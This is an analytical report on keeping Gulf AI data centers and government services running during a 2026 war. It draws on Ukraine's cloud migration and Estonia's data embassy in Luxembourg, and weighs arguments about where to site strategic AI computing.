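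Amazon sent rugged, suitcase-sized storage devices to Ukraine, and people carried some of the country's data out on them by road. Ukraine moved more than 10 petabytes to Amazon's cloud on these devices and over the internet. Sending that much over a 10-gigabit-per-second line at full speed would take about three months.

The Gulf states would find parts of Ukraine's approach harder to copy. Ukraine had land borders with countries that were not being bombed, and it was moving databases and ordinary applications that needed few GPUs. Even so, Ukraine's change of law is the better model, because it allowed the country to start moving data out while the data center still worked.

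### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

Estonia planned for such a loss in peacetime. After cyberattacks in 2007 that lasted 22 days, its diplomats began carrying hard drives of important state data to Estonian embassies, according to *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion* (Allan, 2026). The government later rented a dedicated room in a state-owned data center in Luxembourg. Writers date this first digital embassy to 2015, when the project began, 2017, when the two countries signed the agreement, or 2019, when the first backup arrived.

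Estonia has an unusually strong reason to want copies of its registers abroad. According to the OECD's *Establishing the first Data Embassy in the world*, some essential registers, such as the land register, exist only in digital form, and only the digital version counts as legal evidence. Estonia could not fall back on paper deeds if it lost the files.

The agreement is short, and its full text is in Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill that put it before Luxembourg's parliament:

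- No Luxembourg official may enter the room without Estonia's approval. The agreement presumes approval in a fire or another emergency that needs immediate action.
- Luxembourg's authorities can't search or seize the servers or the data, and Estonia may encrypt whatever it sends.
- Luxembourg must protect the room as well as it protects its own premises. If communications fail, the room gets the same priority as a foreign embassy.
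- Estonia may not use the room for anything other than the agreed purpose.
- Either country can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg may then hand the data only to a legal representative of Estonia, and must guard it like its own archives if it can't identify one.

The last provision would matter if Russia occupied Estonia and installed a government that demanded the files. Estonia has also taken a technical precaution. Allan Allmere, the official who led the project, told Politico that nobody, not even an official held at gunpoint, can delete the Luxembourg copy remotely.

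Under the bill, the room is not legally an embassy, the Vienna Convention on diplomatic relations doesn't apply to it, and its staff get no immunity. Siim Sikkut, then Estonia's chief information officer, therefore went too far when he told Euronews (2019) that the room is "our territory, our jurisdiction." Estonia has a set of promises from one friendly government. These are still much stronger than an ordinary cloud contract, which leaves data abroad subject to the host's courts and warrants, as the Gartner analyst Daniel Nieto told Allan.

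The arrangement is also cheap. Estonia paid €2.2 million for the first five-year lease, and a European Union fund covered 85 percent of the costs, according to ERR News' *Estonia mulling new data embassy outside of Europe*. The lease let Estonia store copies of about a dozen registers.

Storing the registers is much simpler than running a state from them. Estonia's official website describes the site as able to operate critical services, but in 2021 Sikkut still called this a vision for the future. One difficulty is that the two copies of a register can diverge. If the cable to Luxembourg fails while both sites are accepting changes, a clerk in Tallinn could record the sale of a house to one buyer while an official abroad records its sale to another. When the link returns, the land register would list two owners. Letting only one site accept changes prevents this, but when the connection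 is lost, it is unclear from either site whether the other has failed or only the cable has.

Estonia is now trying to go further by building applications to run on Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds as well as the state's own, according to UA.News' *Estonia prepares public services to operate from abroad in case of occupation*, which draws on Politico. The applications would run in Luxembourg and elsewhere in Europe. The plan makes Estonia less dependent on any one building but more dependent on two American companies.

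### What the Gulf states are negotiating

No Gulf state had a digital embassy abroad as of October 2026, according to EnterpriseAM. Jesse Marks told the outlet that the Emiratis had been "at the forefront of the conversation" and had probably held some talks with possible hosts.

The UAE's best-documented proposal is with India. In January 2026 the two governments agreed to explore data embassies in each other's territory, as part of a partnership that also includes 2 gigawatts of data centers. They still have to settle who has jurisdiction, who may enter and who resolves disputes. Computer Weekly also mentions UAE agreements with France and Italy, but an agreement does not mean that a facility is operating.

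Gulf states have been more active in offering to host other countries' data. Bahrain passed a law for this in 2018. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would keep foreign data hosted there under its home country's law, as Ashurst's *Saudi Arabia's Bold Move* explains. In January 2026, five weeks before the war, G42 was inviting foreign governments to keep their data in its "digital embassies," according to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026).

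The war badly weakened that offer. Treaty immunity from search doesn't protect a server from a drone, and a foreign government that kept its only backup in a Bahraini building that was hit would have lost it. Nighat (2026) adds in *Data embassies* that such projects depend on the host's stability and on the same private companies whose centralized systems were already vulnerable. Her criticism is fair for a live service on a foreign company's cloud, but it matters less for an encrypted backup that Estonia or the UAE can read without the host's help.

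A host may hesitate to accept a request that Marks paraphrases as "Can I run sensitive workloads on your territory, but you can't see it." If the guest secretly ran military software there, an enemy might gain a lawful reason to bomb a building in the host's territory. Estonia's agreement forbids misuse, but Luxembourg can't walk in and check. Luxembourg accepted that risk from a close ally that wanted a room for backups. Xavier Bettel, now Luxembourg's deputy prime minister, told Politico that the country hosts such sites for its reputation, not for money.

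Hosting AI would ask more of a host state, which would have to supply far more electricity for GPUs than for a few racks of land records. The guest state might also need American approval to put advanced chips there. Guests have worries too, because whoever controls a data center can in theory see what runs inside it. Yasir Atalan expects progress on government data to depend on each state holding something of the other's. Marks thinks a simpler emergency arrangement will probably come first.

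### Neighbors and emergency clauses

Atalan wants the Gulf states to back up each other's data centers, so that if Iran disabled those in the UAE, servers in Saudi Arabia or Qatar would take over. He suggests starting with joint drills, shared rules on which data may cross borders, and agreed methods of rerouting traffic. These steps cost little and would reveal legal obstacles before an emergency.

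Capacity limits how much work the neighbors could take over. The UAE has 476 of the Gulf's roughly 1,060 megawatts of capacity. To take over all its work, the other five states would have to keep more than 80 percent of their own capacity idle, so a mutual plan could cover only a short list of essential services. The neighbors are also likely to be in the same war, as Bahrain and the UAE were in March.

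Atalan therefore also recommends backup capacity in the United States, India, Singapore, Turkey and Europe. Customers began looking there without waiting for governments. He reports that Indian data center companies received inquiries for up to 500 megawatts within a couple of weeks. That is nearly half of the Gulf's operating capacity, so the inquiries probably included future growth or multiple inquiries from the same customers. Singapore has been less suitable for AI since Washington's November licensing rule.

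Marks proposes that cloud contracts require providers to be able to shift critical AI systems to an allied country "within minutes of a disruption." The contracts would also settle in advance the data transfer methods and who may order the move, which would save days of argument. But the clause would help little unless the customer also pays for copies and idle GPUs in the allied country. At the price in OpenAI's reported deal with Oracle, reserving one megawatt would cost about $13 million a year. That capacity would be plenty for a city's AI assistant, and a government could easily afford it. Reserving 100 megawatts would cost $1.3 billion a year.

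### Doing without the computers

Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's mobile app was down for 48 hours in early March, and the disruption also affected its call center. Branches, cash machines and web banking kept working, so most customers still had some way to reach their money, according to Khan (2026), in *ADCB restores digital banking services after 48-hour disruption*. The bank did not say what caused the disruption.

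A manual substitute must not depend on the system it replaces. When a cloud service fails, a clinic can register patients on paper if nurses have a recent printout of allergies and prescriptions, but not if those records exist only in that cloud. Staff also forget how to work by hand unless they practice, and they cannot take over work that people never did by hand, such as checking every card payment for fraud in a fraction of a second.

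### If the cables fail too

A copy abroad protects against the loss of data centers at home, but users may be unable to reach it if cables are cut. A copy at home protects against that. Marks warns that cutting the Gulf's connections, which run through two narrow seas, would isolate the region's cloud services even if every data center survived.

| Measure | If only the data centers are lost | If the cables fail as well |
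|---|---|---|
| Backup abroad | Data survives, and engineers must rebuild the service | Data survives, but residents can't reach it |
| Service already running abroad | Residents can keep using it, with a longer delay | It works only for people outside the country |
| Digital embassy | Same as a backup or service abroad, with protection from the host's courts | Officials in exile can use it, but residents can't |
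| Backup in a neighboring Gulf state | Works if the war spares the neighbor | Works if a land cable survives |
| Emergency clause in a contract | Works if copies and GPUs are waiting | The provider can't move anything that isn't already abroad |
| Manual substitutes | Slow service | Slow service, if staff hold records locally |

Satellites could fill part of the gap for services that send little data. If each of TAMM's 27,000 daily transactions needed a megabyte, which is generous for a form and a few lines of text, the total would be 27 gigabytes a day, or an average of 2.5 megabits per second. Even if the busiest hour needed ten times that rate, a few ordinary satellite internet terminals could carry it. People would connect over the country's own network to a government office, which would send their requests by satellite to servers in Europe or India.

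That would work only if engineers had set up the foreign service, the dishes and the local connection before the war.

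## Should the most important computing be built in exposed regions?

Operators cannot move a gigawatt of GPUs away from a war, so the most important choice for the largest AI sites is where to build them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment wants the most important computing kept in the United States or in safer allied countries. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute wants the Gulf to keep building and to defend what it builds. They disagree less than these positions suggest, because Winter-Levy accepts some data centers in the Gulf and Soliman warns against putting gigawatts into a single cluster.

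### The case against

Winter-Levy first made his case before the war, and it was then mainly about control. In May 2025 the Trump administration was about to approve large chip sales to the Gulf. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *Don’t Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, compared this to Russia selling Alaska cheaply before anyone found oil there. They objected that Gulf governments were close to China and spied on American citizens, and that the United States would swap its old dependence on Gulf oil for a new one. Marks recalls that Winter-Levy and Chris Chivvis had also warned in the Washington Post that drones made the UAE and Saudi Arabia dangerous places for critical AI data centers.

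The argument now has four premises:

- Computing is becoming essential to military power and to the economy.
- An enemy can strike a site in the Gulf, and the host government can withhold it.
- Protecting the site uses up the savings from building there.
- The United States and safer allies have room to build instead.

Soliman accepts that computing is important, and Iran has shown that it can strike. No Gulf state is yet known to have withheld computing. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that even a single-digit share of world supply could give its hosts power similar to OPEC's over oil, if they could credibly take it offline. That seems overstated, because GPUs last only three to five years. Abu Dhabi could cut off its American customers once, but Washington could then refuse to replace the chips.

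Winter-Levy has told reporters that hardening a data center is expensive. But when he, Phillips-Robins and their colleagues modeled the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries, they found that construction costs matter little. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 percent of the upfront cost and are priced much the same everywhere. Delay matters far more. Each year of delay costs an American site about 5.5 percent of its lifetime value, more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled.

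Without a war, the UAE came first of the ten. Phillips-Robins and colleagues then tried two wars:

| Case | Delay to the UAE site | Rise in construction costs | War insurance, per year | UAE's returns against the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% ahead |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% of the capital cost | 1.7% behind |
| Long war | 1 year | 20% | 1% of the capital cost | 7.8% behind |

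Neither war case quite fits what has happened. The first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus were roughly on schedule in the fall of 2026, so the delay there has been shorter than in the short-war case. But insurance may cost much more than in the long-war case. The same paper cites an estimate that the price of $100 million of Gulf war cover rose to $5 million, nineteen times its earlier level. If that is a yearly premium, it is five times the long-war rate. A 100-megawatt site costing $5 billion would then pay $250 million a year, and a little over two years of premiums would cost as much as a year's delay. So the war has probably wiped out the Gulf's advantage for a new project, more because of insurance and lost time than the price of walls and nets.

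### The case for

Soliman also took his position before the attacks. Soliman (2025), in *Why the US should build data centers in Dubai and Riyadh*, described the Gulf as a future back end for AI in Asia and Africa, running on American technology. After the attacks he told DW that "the political risk profile has changed, but the fundamentals haven't changed." His argument runs like this:

- Iran wanted to frighten investors away, and construction went on anyway.
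- Patient capital and cheap energy are scarce elsewhere, and the Gulf is close to users in South Asia and East Africa.
- Enemies go after every valuable industry in wartime, so being a target is no reason not to build.
- Ukraine, South Korea and Taiwan all built up strategic industries under threat.

Construction did continue, but builders who have already spent billions have good reason to finish. Iran also got some of the hesitation it wanted. More than six months after the first strikes, OpenAI still hadn't signed its lease, according to the Wall Street Journal, and The Straits Times reported in September that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus. Doug Madory, an internet analyst, overstated the effect when he told the Journal that data centers were like ships in the Strait of Hormuz: "if you hit two, you scare the others off." In April, more than a month into the war, Deutsche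 Bank's Adrian Cox ranked Saudi Arabia and the UAE the third and fourth most attractive places to build data centers, behind Virginia and Texas, according to Tom's Hardware.

Capital is a weaker reason to build in the Gulf than Soliman suggests, because a Gulf fund could pay for a site in Texas or Canada, although it may insist on something at home in return. Much of Abu Dhabi's money already goes into American AI. Cheap energy is also a weak reason, since electricity usually costs less than a tenth of an AI data center's revenue, and it might not stay cheap. Soliman concedes that Iranian strikes on Gulf power plants would be "a different order of risk."

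Nearness to users is his best reason, though it hardly matters for training.

The historical examples help Soliman's case less than they first appear to. Soliman (2026), in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions*, argues that there is a playbook for building AI infrastructure in contested territory, and Foreign Policy (2026) summed up his advice as mirroring Kyiv's response to Russian threats. Ukraine did expand its arms industry under bombardment, but it protected its government data by sending it abroad, which is closer to Winter-Levy's advice. Its domestic data centers suffered badly when the power failed. The columnist Fazal Ali notes that Russia had destroyed about half of Ukraine's generating capacity by June 2024, causing widespread outages.

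South Korea put much of its new heavy industry in the southeast, about as far from North Korea as possible. Taiwan's chip industry grew enormously under Chinese threats, and its customers now worry about it more than about any other supplier. In May 2025, Democratic senators including Mark Warner and Jeanne Shaheen warned that the United States could come to depend on the Middle East for AI as it does on Taiwan for chips, according to Parkiet's *Iran burzy amerykańskie marzenia o AI w Zatoce Perskiej* (2025).

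### Where the two sides really disagree

The best answer to Soliman's point about wartime targets is that data centers have much more choice than oil facilities about where they operate. Winter-Levy himself puts data centers and refineries in the same class of target, and he told Bisnow that the strikes were "a harbinger of what's to come." But Saudi Arabia kept processing crude at Abqaiq after the 2019 attack because the oil fields are nearby, while a training cluster can go anywhere with enough power. Most of the Gulf's planned data center capacity hasn't been built yet.

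Winter-Levy's side also has a reply to the high interception rates Soliman cites. A Carnegie Endowment commentary from March argues that shooting down most drones is probably not enough for companies deciding where to expand, since they can build somewhere safer.

Soliman's strongest reply is to ask where else the computing would go and how soon that site would have power. An American site can't train models while it spends years waiting for a grid connection or for approval from a hostile county board. So the argument depends largely on how hard it is to build in the United States and how much safer the alternatives are.

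### How hard is it to build in the United States?

Adding power there is slow. A new power source took an average of five years to connect to the grid in 2023, up from less than two in the early 2000s, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive, and sometimes five. Many developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by burning gas on site, but GE Vernova, one of the largest makers of gas turbines, has sold out through 2028.

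Local opposition is growing too. On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, by CNBC's count. Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat* recounts that President Trump ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to speed up data center permits. But the federal government has limited power to overcome local opposition, because counties mostly control what companies build on private land, and states and regional operators run most of the grid.

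American companies build data centers quickly. A typical US project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips, compared with 22 in the UAE before the war, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. OpenAI powered up the first 147 megawatts of its site in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months.

Those timelines somewhat understate how long projects take in the United States. They leave out the early stage of finding land and getting local permission, when a lost ballot measure hurts a project, and the American figure mostly reflects friendly places such as Texas. The actual gap for a project starting now is probably more than two months.

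If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth in the Carnegie ranking, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Three of those four are outside the Gulf, so American delays support building in Canada as much as in Abu Dhabi. But the ranking is for 100-megawatt sites, and the best location depends on size. A five-gigawatt site running all year would use about 44 terawatt-hours, roughly half of Finland's electricity consumption. Canada could absorb that demand more easily.

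### Are the alternatives safer?

Data centers also come under fire outside the Gulf. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) counts Russia and Ukraine as part of the same new front. Security experts told Bisnow that Americans should take the threat seriously at home too. Distance offers less protection than it used to. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and hit bombers thousands of kilometers from the border, and a similar team could attack a data center's chillers in Virginia.

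Some of the proposed alternatives also have dangerous neighbors. In 2025 Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggested Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway, and the last two border Russia.

Sites in exposed regions differ from those elsewhere in how often an enemy can attack them. Abu Dhabi is within about 320 kilometers of Iran, a distance a Shahed drone can fly in less than two hours, and Iran can launch hundreds of these drones every week. Saboteurs in Texas would probably get one attempt before the police found them. An attack on Finland would also risk war with all of NATO, whereas no Gulf state has an American defense treaty of that kind. Winter-Levy's premise is true as a matter of degree, but it doesn't justify leaving a site in Virginia or Finland unprotected.

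### Dividing the work by importance

Most compromise proposals sort computing work by importance and place the most important part outside exposed regions. In 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed letting American companies build some Gulf data centers with partners such as G42, but not move their largest and most advanced operations there. Emirati companies would get only enough chips to train models a generation behind the leading ones. Soliman starts from the same idea and would base a site's level of protection on its size and function.

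| Work | Sensible place for it | Reason | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial inference for nearby users | The Gulf | People are waiting for answers | Customers may come to depend on it |
| Gulf public services | At home, with a working copy abroad | Residents need it even if cables fail | Privacy laws may forbid the copy |
| Training leading models | The United States or a safer ally | No user is waiting, and the weights are worth stealing | The same chips can train and serve |
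| Military work | Separate military sites | Mixing it with civilian work can make the building a lawful target | Armies like the big commercial clouds |

Computing can be important for strategy or for safety. Stopping the training of a leading model matters to the competition with China but hurts nobody that day, while the failure of a small model that triages hospital patients could kill someone that night, even though almost no strategist cares about it. Winter-Levy's rule concerns strategic importance, so a government that adopted it would still have to address systems like the hospital model.

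Enforcement is also difficult because GPUs bought to run chatbots can later be used to train models, so regulators would have to limit the size of the site or the number of chips. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) offered thresholds counted in Nvidia's older H100 chips. They considered tens of thousands over two or three years a manageable risk. More than about 400,000 over two years would put Gulf companies on track for sites as large as those of the leading AI companies, and a single company with more than a million by 2027 could build the world's biggest training cluster. They also wanted the chips split among several companies to make it harder for a government to pool them.

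Fixed thresholds like these quickly become outdated. Qatar's state AI company may now buy 100,000 advanced chips through 2028. These are equivalent to between 250,000 and 500,000 H100s, so the purchase could fall above or below the 400,000 threshold. Yet OpenAI's New Mexico site should have about ten times as much computing power by 2028.

### Capping the share in one region

If a cap on computing in exposed regions is set as a percentage of each company's total, the amount allowed grows with the industry. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, which the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025, would have let each trusted American company put up to 7 percent of its computing in any one country from a large group that included the Gulf states. A company with a million GPUs could have installed 70,000 in the UAE.

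If the company lost all of them, replacing that 7 percent of its computing would take about three weeks at the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, or about nine weeks at 50 percent a year. That assumes new chips keep arriving, which they wouldn't in a war over Taiwan.

The rule was a weak limit on war damage because it capped each country separately, and one war can reach several countries. At 7 percent each, the six Gulf states could together have held 42 percent of a company's computing, all within range of the same enemy. A separate 25 percent limit on all computing outside the closest allies would have prevented this, but a company that lost a quarter of its computing would still need about three months to replace it at the recent rate and more than eight at the slower one. A cap meant to limit war damage should apply to the Gulf as a whole.

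OpenAI has lined up about 10 gigawatts in the United States, so the gigawatt it once planned to use in Abu Dhabi would be about 9 percent of its total. Under a 7 percent cap, OpenAI would have to take a smaller share or wait until it had a little over 14 gigawatts in all. The first 200 megawatts would be well under the cap.

A cap doesn't control which work goes into the permitted share. A company could stay under 7 percent and still keep a hospital's only records in an exposed region, so a cap works best alongside some sorting of work by importance.

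Another option is to charge companies for the risk. In June 2025, after the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, the former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger said the planners of giant Gulf data centers hadn't done their homework. He suggested that Congress require American companies building there to contribute $3 billion a year to their defense, Parkiet reported. Spread over a finished 5-gigawatt campus, that is about 6.8 cents a kilowatt-hour, which would roughly double Abu Dhabi's price for electricity. Under the Carnegie model, a company should be willing to pay that much to open a year sooner, but not two months sooner. The charge would discourage projects that were in the Gulf for small savings. It would be highest per kilowatt-hour for early projects, because with only one gigawatt running, $3 billion would come to 34 cents.

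### Where should an ambulance system run?

Suppose the UAE's health officials want an AI system that listens to emergency calls, writes down the address and symptoms, and suggests which ambulance to send. Before choosing a location, they would need to know:

- **What happens when it stops.** Dispatchers can take calls by hand, if they still practice.
- **How much computing it needs.** At 2,000 three-minute calls a day, about four are in progress at any moment. Allowing for 20 at busy times, two servers with eight GPUs each should be enough.
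- **How much delay callers will tolerate.** Frankfurt adds about 50 milliseconds, which nobody on the phone would notice.
- **What could destroy every copy at once.** A war could reach any site in the Gulf, and cut cables could put Frankfurt out of reach.
- **Who may hold the data.** Officials would need permission to send medical details abroad before a war starts, and a foreign host might be able to read them while the system is running.
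- **Who else uses the building.** If an army rents space there, it may be a lawful target.
- **What a thief would gain.** Very little, if the system uses a model that anyone can buy.

The answers support building in the exposed region, because the callers are there and the system is small enough to copy. Officials could put two servers in each of two dispatch centers that have their own generators, and two more in Europe. All six would cost around $2 million, based on a price of about $3 million for a rack of 72 GPUs.

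Suppose American officials have to decide whether a developer may train its next flagship model in Abu Dhabi, on 400,000 GPUs. No users are waiting on a training run, no one has 400,000 spare GPUs to take over if the site is hit, and a thief would gain a great deal by stealing the model. The Gulf might save time, though. If the site there opens two months before the American one, and a strike would set the developer back a year, training in the Gulf saves time on average only if the chance of a strike before training ends is below one in six. Iran has threatened that campus by name and the war isn't settled, so reasonable people could put the chance above or below that.

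If local opposition delays the American site by another year, the Gulf's lead grows to 14 months, and the Gulf site would be the better choice on time alone, whatever the risk of a strike. Officials would then have to compare it with a Canadian site. If one could open three months after Abu Dhabi's, the highest acceptable chance of a strike would drop to one in four, before counting the risk of stolen weights or demands from the host government.
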